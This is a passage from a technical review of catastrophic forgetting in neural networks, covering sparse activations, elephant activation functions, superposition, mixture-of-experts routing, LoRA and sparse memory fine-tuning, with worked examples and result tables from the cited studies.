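Bricken and colleagues then removed or changed one component at a time in a network with 1,000 units and ten winners, which scored 63% when complete:

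| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Allow negative weights | 57% |
| Train with momentum | 54% |
| Keep the winners' full activations | 38% |
| Start with k at its target | 35% |
| Train with the Adam optimizer | 23% |
| Stop scaling weights and inputs to length 1 | 20% |
| Add a bias to the hidden units | 20% |
| Add a bias to the output units | 20% |

Without the length constraint or with a hidden bias, the layer still activated only ten units per image, but it forgot almost everything. A few units grew larger weights or biases than the rest and were active for every input, so training on each new pair of classes overwrote what they had learned. French's Congress network had failed in a similar way, with sparse codes that used the same few units for both parties.

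The claim that silent units keep their weights assumes that a zero gradient means no change, and the Adam result shows that this assumption can fail. Optimizers with momentum, including Adam, which is standard for training language models, update weights using a running average of past gradients. With a typical momentum setting of 0.9, only a tenth of the movement caused by one gradient happens immediately. The rest happens in later steps, when the unit may be silent and the network may be learning something else. Bricken and colleagues call this the stale momentum problem and avoided it by using plain gradient descent.

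A 2018 comparison by Kemker and colleagues was also less favorable to sparse coding. They tested five kinds of remedy for catastrophic forgetting, and the sparse-coding method had mixed results. The best remedy depended on the type of data and how the new material arrived, and none of the five solved the problem.

The degree of sparsity also matters. In a 2024 study of online world models, which learn from a stream of experience to predict how an environment will change, gradient descent needed a code with only about 40 of 9,000 features active. That is about 0.4%, the level McClelland and Goddard estimated for the rat's dentate gyrus. Two random patterns of 40 features share 0.2 features on average, whereas at the fly's 5% activity, each pattern would have 450 active features and two would share more than 22. Ordinary networks are much less sparse. Bricken and colleagues cite findings that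 up to 90% of units are inactive in some later transformer layers, which leaves at least 10% active.

### Frozen features and learned features

All the successful networks described above had a frozen feature network underneath. Lan and Mahmood (2023) argued mathematically in *Elephant Neural Networks* that sparse activations limit forgetting when only a linear readout learns, but not when the features learn too.

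With a linear readout, interference depends on φ(A)·φ(B), which is usually close to zero for sparse codes. When the hidden layer learns too, the gradients of all the weights take the place of φ. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the dot product of the gradients is:

φ(A)·φ(B) + (A·B + 1) × the sum over hidden units of u²·φ′(A)·φ′(B)

Here u is a unit's outgoing weight, and φ′(A) is the slope of its activation function at A, which is how strongly its output responds to a small change in its input. The first term comes from the outgoing weights and the second from the incoming weights and biases. Lan and Mahmood's version moves u outside the sum, which is not exact in general, but their argument depends only on whether the slopes overlap.

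A unit whose activation is zero can still have a steep slope. The tanh function, for example, is zero at zero and levels off at 1 and −1. If a tanh unit's total input is 0 for A and 1 for B, its activation for A is zero, so it adds nothing to the first term. But its slope is 1 for A and 0.42 for B, so it adds to the second term. Training on B changes the unit's incoming weights, which may make its activation for A nonzero.

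The extra property a network needs is therefore sparse gradients, meaning that most units also have a slope near zero for any given input. Lan and Mahmood designed a bell-shaped activation function with both properties:

elephant(z) = 1 / (1 + |z/a|^d)

The constant a sets the width of the bell, and d sets the steepness of its sides. With a = 1 and d = 8, the output is 0.996 at z = 0.5, 0.5 at z = 1 and 0.004 at z = 2. The slope is large only near z = 1 and z = −1, so two inputs that give a unit different values of z will rarely both fall where the slope is large.

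Lan and Mahmood proved that the dot product of the gradients is exactly zero if d is infinite and the two items' inputs to every hidden unit differ by more than 2a. The second condition is demanding because it must hold for every unit. When d is infinite, the function also becomes a box with no slope except at its edges, so the hidden weights almost never learn, and the network is close to having a fixed code again. The theorem therefore doesn't show how well the function protects a network that is learning useful features, which has to be tested in experiments with finite values of d.

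In one experiment, a network with 1,000 hidden units had to learn a sine curve from 200 points, presented once each from left to right. This is hard because each update can disturb the part of the curve already learned. Networks with standard activation functions did poorly, including ones designed to produce sparse representations. The elephant network, with d = 8, had a very low error. The same paper also reports strong results on handwritten digits learned two classes at a time in a single pass, without stored examples or pretraining.

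*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) extended the tests to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. As the agent's behavior changes, so does the data it trains on, so it can forget even within a single task. Agents normally reduce this forgetting by storing past experience and training on it again. When they could store very little, networks with elephant functions performed as well as standard ones or better, on tasks from simple control problems to Atari games. Elephant functions also helped when agents could store a lot.

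The argument doesn't apply to top-k in the same way, because a silenced unit has zero slope, meaning that small changes in its input don't change its output. This fits Bricken and colleagues' result, in which the sparse layer's incoming weights did learn and most old classes survived, though the layers underneath were frozen. When Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse layer together with the feature network in initial experiments, many units died and the network failed to retain old classes. They attribute this largely to the features changing throughout training.

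The formula suggests that this happens because a top-k layer sends gradients back through its winners into the layers below, where the codes are dense and every item uses most of the weights. Updating those layers changes the input to the sparse layer, so an old image may activate different winners, whose outgoing weights were not trained to predict its class. Sparsity would protect old behavior only if gradients were sparse in every layer that continues to train. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model updates all of its layers, so it is closer to the case that failed than to the benchmarks where sparsity worked.

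### Superposition

Top-k limits how many units are active, but a single unit can still help represent several features, which are properties of the input that the layer represents as directions in activation space. Networks often store more features than a layer has units, so the features' directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. For example, two units can represent two features without overlap, or three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. With three features, each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5, so an update to one feature also affects the other two.

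"Sparse" can also describe features that are rarely present in the input. Superposition works best with such features because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other. Sparse features therefore encourage a network to overlap its codes, and this can happen even in a layer whose activations are kept sparse to reduce overlap.

Superposition is hard to measure in ordinary networks because nobody has a complete list of their features. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (June 2026), Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues built artificial data in which they knew every feature. A fixed random network turned each short list of active features into a signal, and a fixed rule assigned its class. A trainable network with fewer hidden dimensions than features then learned to classify the signals in a series of tasks, each with its own set of features.

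At each point in training, Wasilewski and colleagues presented every feature on its own, recorded the activation pattern it produced, and took the length of that pattern as the feature's strength. To measure a feature's superposition, they projected the patterns of all other features onto its direction, squared the length of each projection and added up the squares. In the example with three features of length 1, each has a superposition score of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. They counted a feature as forgotten when its strength fell, and fitted an equation that predicted the change in strength from the feature's strength, its superposition and the time since it first appeared.

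Features lost the most strength when they were both weak and heavily overlapping with other features. Strong features were much less sensitive to overlap, and for some of the strongest, more overlap came with slightly better retention. Newly learned features were more fragile than older ones. Superposition rose during training but dropped briefly each time a new task began.

The same overlap does less relative damage to a stronger feature. If training on other features shifts a pattern by 0.1, a feature of length 0.2 changes by half, while one of length 2 changes by only 5%. In the dot-product formula, overlap determines how far an answer moves, but whether the answer becomes wrong also depends on how much margin it had.

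Sparser features produced more superposition but not always more forgetting, because their representations also tended to be stronger. Tasks made of sparser features also spread over more directions in the hidden layer. These results suggest that overlap alone does not reliably predict forgetting, as French found for activation overlap in 1994.

The evidence comes only from a small artificial system, and a feature's length is an incomplete measure of memory. A feature could keep its length but rotate, and the output layer might then no longer decode it correctly. All the runs also used replay, which mixes some old examples into training on new tasks. Weak features might fare worse without replay, and customers who fine-tune a language model usually don't have its earlier training data.

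## Mixture-of-experts models: sending inputs to separate parameters

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model silences whole sub-networks, called experts, where a top-k layer silences individual units. A router sends each input to a few experts, and only those experts learn from it. If old and new tasks went to different experts, training on the new task would not change the parameters used for the old one. Many large language models already contain MoE layers, but in experiments these layers protect old learning much less than the design suggests, often because of the router.

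### How an MoE layer works

In a language model, an MoE layer usually replaces the feed-forward network, the part of each transformer layer that processes every token (a word or piece of a word) on its own. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning*, write the layer's output for an input x as:

MoE(x) = the sum, over the k selected experts, of R_j(x)·E_j(x)

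Here E_j(x) is the output of expert j, and R_j(x) is the weight that the router gives it. The usual computation has four steps:

1. The router has a list of weights w_j for each expert and scores the expert as h_j = w_j·x.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It turns their scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by dividing exp(h_j) by the sum of exp(h) over the selected experts.
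4. The layer runs the selected experts and adds up their outputs in those proportions.

If the router scores four experts 2, 1, 0 and −1 and runs the top two (k = 2), the first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Designs that run only one expert usually compute the weights over all the experts, because otherwise the chosen expert's weight would always be 1 and the router could not learn from the error.

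Backpropagation gives an idle expert's weights zero gradient, just as it does for a silenced unit's weights. The zero gradients therefore cover whole blocks of weights, which sparse activations alone do not guarantee. Momentum can still change these weights for a while, as it did in Bricken and colleagues' sparse layer.

### When routing keeps two tasks apart

Take a layer with two experts that runs one of them. The router's weights are (1, 0) for expert 1 and (0, 1) for expert 2. An old item A reaches the router as (1, 0.6), so it scores 1 and 0.6 and goes to expert 1. What happens to A during training on a new item B depends on where B goes and on whether the router changes:

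- **Disjoint experts.** If B is (0.6, 1), it goes to expert 2. Expert 1 doesn't change, and as long as the router doesn't change either, the answer to A stays exactly the same.
- **A shared expert.** If B is (1, 0.8), it also goes to expert 1. Training on B changes the weights that A depends on, and the two items interfere as they would in an ordinary network.
- **A router that has moved.** B is (0.6, 1) again and goes to expert 2, but training also adds half of B's input to the router's weights for expert 2, which become (0.3, 1.5). A's score for expert 2 rises from 0.6 to 1.2, above its score of 1 for expert 1. A now goes to an expert that never learned it, although expert 1 still has everything it learned about A.

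The router is a linear readout of its input, so the dot-product formula applies to it. A's score rose by half of the dot product of the two inputs, 1.2. The experts have separate parameters, but the router chooses between them using a dense code in which similar inputs overlap.

Experts also have to specialize for the separation to matter. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and runs four of them, picked at random, for each token. Two tokens then have a 77% chance of sharing no expert. But after 100 tokens from a new task, the chance that a given expert has never run is below 0.2%. Memory layers, which act like a very large number of very small experts, would leave far more parameters untouched.

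### Silencing units with a task signal

An older method replaces the learned router with a signal that identifies the current task. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, sent this signal to every hidden unit so that each task activated only a sparse, mostly separate set of units. They based this on evidence that the brain releases different sets of dendritic branches from inhibition for different tasks. Synaptic changes for one task then fall mostly on branches that other tasks don't use.

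They tested it on 100 tasks in a row, each using the same handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. Gating and methods that protect important weights were each only partly effective alone. According to *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), gating alone performed worse than synaptic intelligence, one of the weight-protecting methods, but the two together outperformed the other approaches.

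A rough calculation suggests why gating alone is not enough over so many tasks. Suppose each task activates a random fifth of the units in each hidden layer. A weight between two hidden layers changes only if the units at both ends are active, so each task changes 4% of these weights. Any two tasks therefore share few weights, but 98% of the weights that the first task used will change again during the next 99 tasks. Weight protection limits the damage from those later changes.

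With only two tasks, gating alone can prevent forgetting. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* set the gates by hand so that the task signal excited each hidden unit in one task and inhibited it in the other. The network no longer forgot the first task when it trained on the second. An ordinary network trained on a mixture of the two tasks had learned a similar division of units without hand-set gates.

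The method's main weakness is that it needs a task signal, and people who use a language model don't label each request with the training stage it draws on. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* notes that methods of this kind often assume the network always knows its context, and that inferring the context has proved difficult. Kang and colleagues tried to infer it by learning a key (a list of numbers) for each task and picking the task whose key best matches a new input. This is again a kind of router, and it can pick the wrong task when tasks are similar.

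### What the theory proves

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, worked out mathematically when a learned router can keep tasks apart. In their setting, one task arrives per round, drawn at random from a fixed pool of N tasks. Each task has a true weight vector, and the correct output for an input is the dot product of the input with that vector. A round supplies s examples of d numbers each, with s smaller than d, so many different weight vectors fit the examples perfectly.

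In each round, the router sends all the examples to one of M experts, each a linear model. That expert's weights change to the nearest weights that fit the new examples. An expert's error on a task is the squared distance between its weights and the task's true weights. One example in every round contains a signal unique to the task, which the router can learn to recognize.

With a single expert, the average error after T rounds is:

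r^T × (average squared length of the true weights) + (1 − r^T) × (average squared distance between the true weights of two randomly drawn tasks)

Here r = 1 − s/d is the share of directions that one round's examples leave undetermined. The first term is the error of a model that has learned nothing. It shrinks over time, and the second term grows to replace it. With two tasks whose true weights have length 1 and point in opposite directions, the error rises from 1 to 2, so the expert ends up worse than if it had never trained.

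Li and colleagues prove that several experts can avoid this. If the number of experts is at least on the order of N × ln N, then with high probability each expert specializes in one task after about M/η rounds, where η is the router's learning rate. The router then sends each task to an expert that has learned it, and later rounds cause no further forgetting. If there are fewer experts than tasks but the tasks fall into clusters, each expert specializes in one cluster. Some forgetting remains within each cluster, but it is small because the tasks are similar.

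The proof requires the router's training loss to penalize sending a task to an expert whose weights would then have to change a lot, so the router tends to group similar tasks. The router must also stop learning once it has sorted the tasks, because further training shrinks the differences between the experts' scores until it starts to choose the wrong ones. In simulations with six tasks, forgetting rose at first and then fell almost to zero if the router stopped learning, but fluctuated widely if it kept learning.

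Adding more experts did not help beyond a certain point. The early period of trial and error lasts longer when there are more experts to try, and its mistakes persist because the experts stop changing afterwards. Average forgetting falls towards zero only because later rounds add none. If the trial-and-error period ends at round 100, average forgetting at round 1,000 is about a tenth of its value at round 100.

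Li and colleagues' setting favors multiple experts because no single linear model can match two different sets of true weights, so a lone expert would fail even if it trained on a mixture of the tasks. McCloskey and Cohen's addition network, by contrast, forgot only because of the order of training. The tasks in Li and colleagues' setting also recur at random, while a language model rarely sees its safety training again during a customer's fine-tuning. A router that has stopped learning would have to send a completely new task to an existing expert, which might overwrite what that expert knew. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks that learned image tasks, but those tasks also recurred.

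### Adding experts to pretrained models

In most practical tests, researchers freeze a pretrained model and add small trainable experts. The experts often use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that learns small additions to the frozen weights.

MoE-Adapters does this for CLIP, a pretrained model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of possible classes. *Separation and Collaboration* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares MoE-Adapters with other methods on 11 image sets learned one after another, from aircraft and flowers to handwritten digits. The paper reports accuracy on all the sets at the end of training, and accuracy on sets the model had not yet trained on. The second measure shows whether training damages abilities from pretraining.

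| Method | All 11 sets at the end | Sets not yet learned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning all of CLIP on each set in turn | 77.3% | 44.6% |
| MoE-Adapters | 85.0% | 68.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 87.6% | 69.8% |
| A separately fine-tuned model for each set | 89.2% | – |

The last column averages the ten sets after the first. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 25 points on sets not yet learned, and MoE-Adapters avoided almost all of that loss. But the comparison does not show how much routing contributed, because MoE-Adapters also keeps CLIP's own weights frozen. The methods also received the identity of each image's set during the test.

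The gains in language models have been smaller. In an early design, Lifelong-MoE, a language model is pretrained with experts that specialize in different distributions of text. In *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a later design, LoRAMoE, on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes meeting summaries, Python code and science questions. They measured how much the average score on earlier tasks fell after the model learned the later ones. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the score fell by 19.0 points when one set of LoRA weights learned all the tasks and by 11.2 points with LoRAMoE. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it fell by 7.3 points with one set of weights and 5.5 with LoRAMoE. The larger model forgot less with either method, in line with Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that resistance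 to forgetting grows with scale, so routing had less forgetting to prevent.

### The router forgets

In *MoB*, Vyas (2025) argues that learned routers are the main weakness of MoE models that learn tasks in sequence, because training on a new task overwrites the rules that sent old inputs to the right experts. Vyas tested this with four experts on handwritten digits, learned two at a time.

His alternative replaces the learned router with a formula that scores every expert on each batch of training data. The expert with the lowest score trains on the batch. The score is the expert's current error on the batch plus an estimate, based on EWC, of how much old knowledge the expert holds. Vyas describes this as an auction and proves that honest bidding is each expert's best strategy, but the proof matters little here because a formula sets the bids.

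| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 19.8% | 1.00 |
| Four experts, learned router | 19.5% | 0.99 |
| One network with EWC | 28.0% | 0.86 |
| Four experts, random assignment | 46.2% | 0.12 |
| Four experts, auction | 88.8% | 0.12 |

The experts with a learned router did no better than a single unprotected network. This fits Vyas's explanation that the router was at fault, but does not show that it is correct. The router could have sent every task to the same expert, which would then have overwritten what it had learned. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to test each expert directly on the old digits.

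The auction's result is also hard to interpret. Vyas reports a 4.5-fold improvement over the strongest baseline, but the improvement over random assignment, which scored 46.2%, is about 1.9-fold. Random assignment also led to as little forgetting as the auction did. The cost formula uses each image's correct label, which is available only during training, and the paper does not explain how the system chooses an expert for a test image. If it chose experts by their error on the correct label during testing, the reported accuracy would be too high.

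### New experts draw old inputs away

Old experts can lose their inputs even when they are frozen. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies image models that add a new expert for each new task and freeze the old ones. A plot of the routing in one such model showed that images from early tasks were activating experts added much later. The paper calls this routing drift.

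Suppose a layer runs the two experts with the highest scores, and an old image scores 2 for expert 1 and 1 for expert 2. The layer gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a new expert then joins and scores 3 on this image, the layer drops expert 2, lowers expert 1's weight to 0.27, and gives a weight of 0.73 to the new expert, which never trained on the image's class.

Guo and colleagues' repair adds two penalties to the router's training. For the first, they record the mean and variance of the router's inputs for each old class, along with the experts that class used. During later training, they generate artificial router inputs from these statistics and penalize the router for sending them to other experts. This form of replay applies only to the router and needs no stored images. The second penalty discourages the router from overloading a few experts with the current task, so that new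 experts still get used.

They tested both on a frozen vision transformer that learned ten tasks, using ImageNet-R (pictures in unusual styles, such as drawings) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult):

| Router training | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 75.2% | 57.9% |
| Overload penalty only | 76.2% | 59.1% |
| Old routes preserved only | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| Both | 79.4% | 61.8% |

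Used alone, preserving old routes helped more than the overload penalty, which supports the claim that routing drift causes some of the forgetting. The total gain was about four points on each set, in a system whose experts and pretrained layers were already frozen. A language model's routes can also drift, including those for harmful requests.

### What attention does to the router's input

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to a step before the router. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different tokens, and runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. It then merges their results into one vector, which the router uses to choose experts. They claim that this merging makes it hard for the router to separate inputs, not that later training overwrites the attention weights.

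Simple classifiers trained on the router's input could read four properties from that single vector: the subject area, the stance of the text, how common the token is, and its position. Different heads carried most of the information about each property. The router can make only one choice per token, so tokens with many different combinations of properties end up at the same expert.

They measured this mixing with an effective number of combinations for each expert, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the combinations it receives. An expert that receives two combinations equally often has a value of 2, and one that receives them in a 90:10 ratio has a value of about 1.2. The typical value was well above 1 in every layer. After training on a new task, the error on old tokens had risen more for experts with higher values.

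This association doesn't establish that mixing causes the forgetting, and one of Chen and colleagues' measurements suggests otherwise. Gradients for different combinations were close to orthogonal on average, which they take to mean that no single update can suit many combinations. But by the dot-product formula, when gradients are nearly orthogonal, a small update for one combination barely changes the answers for another. Mixing would do serious damage only if some gradients were opposed, or if small effects accumulated over many updates. Their theorem that mixing increases forgetting assumes that updates often harm the combinations they do not suit, so it cannot settle whether mixing causes the forgetting.

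Their proposed fix, MH-MoE, splits the merged vector into one slice per head and gives each slice its own router and experts. The table shows how far the scores on earlier TRACE tasks fell after later training. O-LoRA has no router and keeps the LoRA updates for different tasks orthogonal.

| Method | 0.6-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRAMoE | 11.2 points | 5.5 points |
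| O-LoRA | 8.1 points | 5.4 points |
| MH-MoE | 4.5 points | 5.1 points |

In the smaller model, MH-MoE reduces forgetting by a large amount. To check whether this came only from having more possible routes, Chen and colleagues gave LoRAMoE a similar number of routes (about 65,000) and parameters. LoRAMoE still lost 9.3 points, twice as much as MH-MoE, so separate routing for each slice seems to help in itself. In the larger model, however, MH-MoE reduced forgetting by only 0.4 points compared with LoRAMoE and 0.3 compared with O-LoRA, so there is little reason to expect a large benefit in even larger models.

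### Routing as experts multiply

When a system adds experts for every task, its router has to choose among more and more of them. Zhou and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that this degrades performance because the router overfits. Their method gives each task a fixed group of three experts with its own small router, so the number of experts each router chooses among does not grow. It freezes the group once the task is over.

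A second router chooses among the groups. It always uses the group for the current task, and adds other groups if the input is close enough to the average features of their tasks. In the comparison on 11 image sets, final accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.8% with fixed groups, and to 87.6% when the second router was added. Some of that gain may come from freezing the old groups rather than from limiting the number of choices. In a separate test, three experts per group worked better than fewer or more. This is consistent with the claim about overfitting, but the test covered only very small numbers of experts. Li and colleagues' theory predicts slower convergence with more experts, not steadily worse routing.

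The second router also needs the task's identity. When this is not given at test time, Zhou and colleagues use Qwen-VL, a separate pretrained model that handles both images and text, to match each image to short descriptions of the tasks. In this setting, final accuracy on nine of the sets was 85.5%, against 82.8% for MoE-Adapters. The missing task signal thus comes from a larger model that can already distinguish the tasks without further training.

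### What experts in commercial models are for

Developers of commercial language models adopted mixture-of-experts layers for efficiency. A layer that runs four of its 64 experts for each input has the parameters of all 64 but needs only the computation of four, plus a little for the router. Kang and colleagues describe this as adding capacity without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run the model.

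Nothing in this design makes experts specialize by topic, such as safety or programming. Training usually includes a load-balancing term that pushes the router to use all experts about equally, and Guo and colleagues warn that this term can work against specialization when new experts are added to old ones. Chen and colleagues found that each expert received tokens with many combinations of subject, stance, frequency and position, which suggests that experts don't divide tokens neatly by subject. They measured a small research model, and experts in a large commercial model might divide tokens differently.

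Fine-tuning an MoE model on a new skill may therefore change whether it refuses harmful requests. The router may send the new examples to the same experts as those requests. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model also updates the router and the attention layers, which every request passes through.

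## Sparse updates in language models

When fine-tuning a language model, a developer can freeze nearly all of it and train a different small set of parameters for each new batch of data. This is possible with a memory layer, a large table of trainable parameters from which each token reads only a few rows. Researchers usually compare the results with LoRA.

### What LoRA limits

The addition that LoRA learns for a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices:

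new weights = W + U·D

LoRA adds the product UD to a weight matrix W and trains only U and D. If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 16, U is 2,048 by 16 and D is 16 by 2,048, so LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers. Each row of D picks out one direction in the input, and adding UD is certain to leave the output for an old item unchanged only if that item has no component in any of the 16 directions. Dense activations nearly always have a component in at least one, so the update affects almost every token even though LoRA restricts how the weights can change.

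LoRA tends to forget less than full fine-tuning and also to learn less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares them on RoBERTa, a small language model, trained on a sequence of tasks. Forgetting was 24.2% with full fine-tuning and 1.7% with LoRA, but final average accuracy was 64.8% with full fine-tuning and 59.3% with LoRA. Since LoRA forgot so little, it must have learned the tasks less well. In a longer sequence of six tasks, LoRA's forgetting stayed near zero at first, then jumped when the model was trained on one of the later tasks.

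### How a memory layer works

Each slot in a memory layer's table has a key and a value, both of which are lists of trainable numbers. The layer processes a token as follows:

1. It computes a query, another list of numbers, from the token's activations.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with the keys and selects the k slots with the highest scores.
3. It turns those scores into positive weights that add up to 1, as an MoE router does.
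4. It adds up the selected slots' values in those proportions, scales the result according to the input, and passes it on.

Comparing each query with a million keys would be slow, so the layer builds each key from two halves. A thousand first halves and a thousand second halves combine into a million keys, but the layer needs to compare the query with only 2,000 half-keys.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one feed-forward network in the middle of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with a memory layer. The layer's table had a million slots, each with a value of 1,024 numbers. Four heads each read 32 slots per token, for a total of at most 128 slots, or about 0.01% of the table. Lin and colleagues pretrained the model with this layer in place, so the table already held general knowledge when fine-tuning began.

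Fine-tuning updated only the values. The keys and other layers stayed fixed, so a given text always read the same slots, and the routes could not drift as they do in MoE models. The layer's output is a linear readout of the values, with the read weights serving as φ in the dot-product formula, so two tokens that read no common slots cannot interfere with each other.

### Choosing which slots to train

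Training every slot that the model read for a batch still caused forgetting. Some slots serve general purposes, such as predicting grammar, and the model reads them all the time when processing ordinary text.

Suppose a token in a new fact reads slots 1 and 3 with weights of 0.5 each, and a token in ordinary text reads slots 1 and 5 with weights of 0.5 each. Their overlap is 0.25, and the new token's overlap with itself is 0.5, so a full correction for the new fact shifts the ordinary token's output by half of that correction. If only slot 3 can change, the ordinary token's output doesn't shift, but slot 3 must change twice as much to correct the new fact, which causes a larger shift in the output for any other text that reads it.

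Lin and colleagues therefore train only slots that the new data reads often and ordinary text reads rarely. They rank slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words that distinguish one document from others. The score of slot i is:

score(i) = (c(i) / total reads in the batch) × log((N + 1) / (n(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the batch reads slot i, N is the number of batches in a background sample, and n(i) is the number of those batches that read slot i at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 batches of web text as the background. The background counts are computed once and stored with the model.

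In this example, a batch makes 10,000 reads and the logarithm is the natural one:

| Slot | Reads in the batch | Background batches that read it (of 1,000) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 150 | 499 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 100 | 9 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0.014 |

If the method trains two slots, it picks slots 3 and 4. Ranking by reads alone would pick slots 1 and 2, which the model uses most on ordinary text. All four slots still contribute to the model's output, but only the selected slots receive a gradient.

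Lin and colleagues tested the contribution of the IDF factor by ranking slots only by how often the batch read them. With 500 slots per batch, the model learned about as well as with TF-IDF but forgot more. With only 50 slots, it learned less and forgot more. The model also forgot much more when they drew the background sample from the new facts, because the score no longer steered training away from slots that other kinds of text use.

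### A thousand facts in sequence

In the main test, the model learned 1,000 facts one after another. Lin and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and turned each into a statement. Each training batch consisted of 64 paraphrases of one statement, and the method updated 500 slots per batch. They then measured how far the model's score had fallen on Natural Questions, a different set of factual questions:

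| Method | Fall in score on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two methods. The memory layer alone does not explain the difference in forgetting, because fully fine-tuning the model that contained it caused severe forgetting.

These percentages are relative to a low starting score. The ordinary model, without a memory layer, scored about 0.14 out of 1 on the held-out questions before training, so an 89% drop took it to roughly 0.015. Lin and colleagues also trained the sparse method with plain gradient descent and the others with AdamW, a variant of Adam, because each method did best with that optimizer. The sparse method still forgot less when all three used AdamW. With plain gradient descent, the best LoRA run lost only about a third of its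 held-out score, but it scored 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method. LoRA's 71% drop therefore depends partly on the optimizer, though no LoRA setting matched the sparse method on both measures.

A fall in score also does not prove that the model has lost the facts. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes "spurious" forgetting, in which many old answers shift together. Its conditions are a normalization layer (a step that rescales activations, found in every transformer), questions that share structure, and new answers concentrated in one region of the output space. Transformers trained on invented biographies initially forgot in this way. Training on one fact at a time may concentrate the new answers, so part of the 89% could come from such a shift.

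Lin and colleagues also looked at where the model stored each fact. They identified a core set of slots that the model read for every paraphrase of the fact and for the test question. The core set usually contained 100 to 500 slots, but training fewer was often enough for the model to answer correctly. For example, the fact that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna had a core set of 169 slots, but training 25 was enough. The slots with the highest TF-IDF scores mostly matched the core set, although the scores are computed without the test question.

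In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, and the sparse method updated 10,000 slots per batch. Full fine-tuning and LoRA did better than they had on single facts, probably because the text was more varied. All three methods could reach the same score on questions about the passages, but sparse updates caused much less forgetting.

### Adding memory to an existing model

Few language models have a memory layer, so two follow-ups in 2026 added this kind of layer to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model, after pretraining. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added three memory layers of 16,384 slots each. They first trained these layers on 50,000 chat responses. They then trained them on 60,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, updating 512 slots per layer in each batch.

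They measured forgetting with TriviaQA and with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. They tried a second way of ranking slots, the KL rule, which gives each slot a score of p·log(p/q), where p is the slot's share of the batch's reads and q is its share of background reads. TF-IDF counts how many background batches read a slot, while the KL rule counts how often they read it.

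| Method | Medical exam | TriviaQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory added, KL rule | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Memory added, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.8 |
| Memory replaces existing layers, KL rule | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

With the KL rule, the model forgot almost nothing but gained only 2.5 points on the exam, against 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. With TF-IDF, it barely learned. When Gupta and colleagues also trained a number that scales each memory layer's output, the TF-IDF version gained 2.5 points on the exam but lost 1.1 points on TriviaQA.

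The model may have forgotten little partly because it learned little. Gupta and colleagues ran LoRA at a single setting, so we can't tell whether a gentler LoRA run that also gained 2.5 points would have forgotten as little. They also didn't separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the first training stage.

Their updates were also less sparse over the whole run than in any one step. Three passes through 60,000 questions in batches of 16 take 11,250 steps, and each step trains about 3% of the slots in a layer. If the choices were spread evenly, each slot would change about 350 times. AdamW also uses momentum, which caused the stale momentum problem in Bricken and colleagues' sparse layer, so the selected slots may have kept changing in later steps.

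Replacing existing layers with memory damaged the model much more than adding memory beside them. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) had replaced layers in the same Qwen model and retrained the new layers on chat data to repair the damage. They found that sparse updates then learned new facts faster than full fine-tuning, with less forgetting. Their results are hard to compare with Gupta and colleagues' because the paper reports them only as curves and does not include LoRA. The two papers have the same four authors, so neither is an independent check on the other.

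Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, use a similar table as a fast store. Their layer updates the slots it reads while the model is in use, which lets the model memorize new associations from a long text. They describe this as an episodic memory that complements the general knowledge in the rest of the model. This division of labour resembles the one McClelland and colleagues proposed for the hippocampus and neocortex.

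### Protecting features instead of weights

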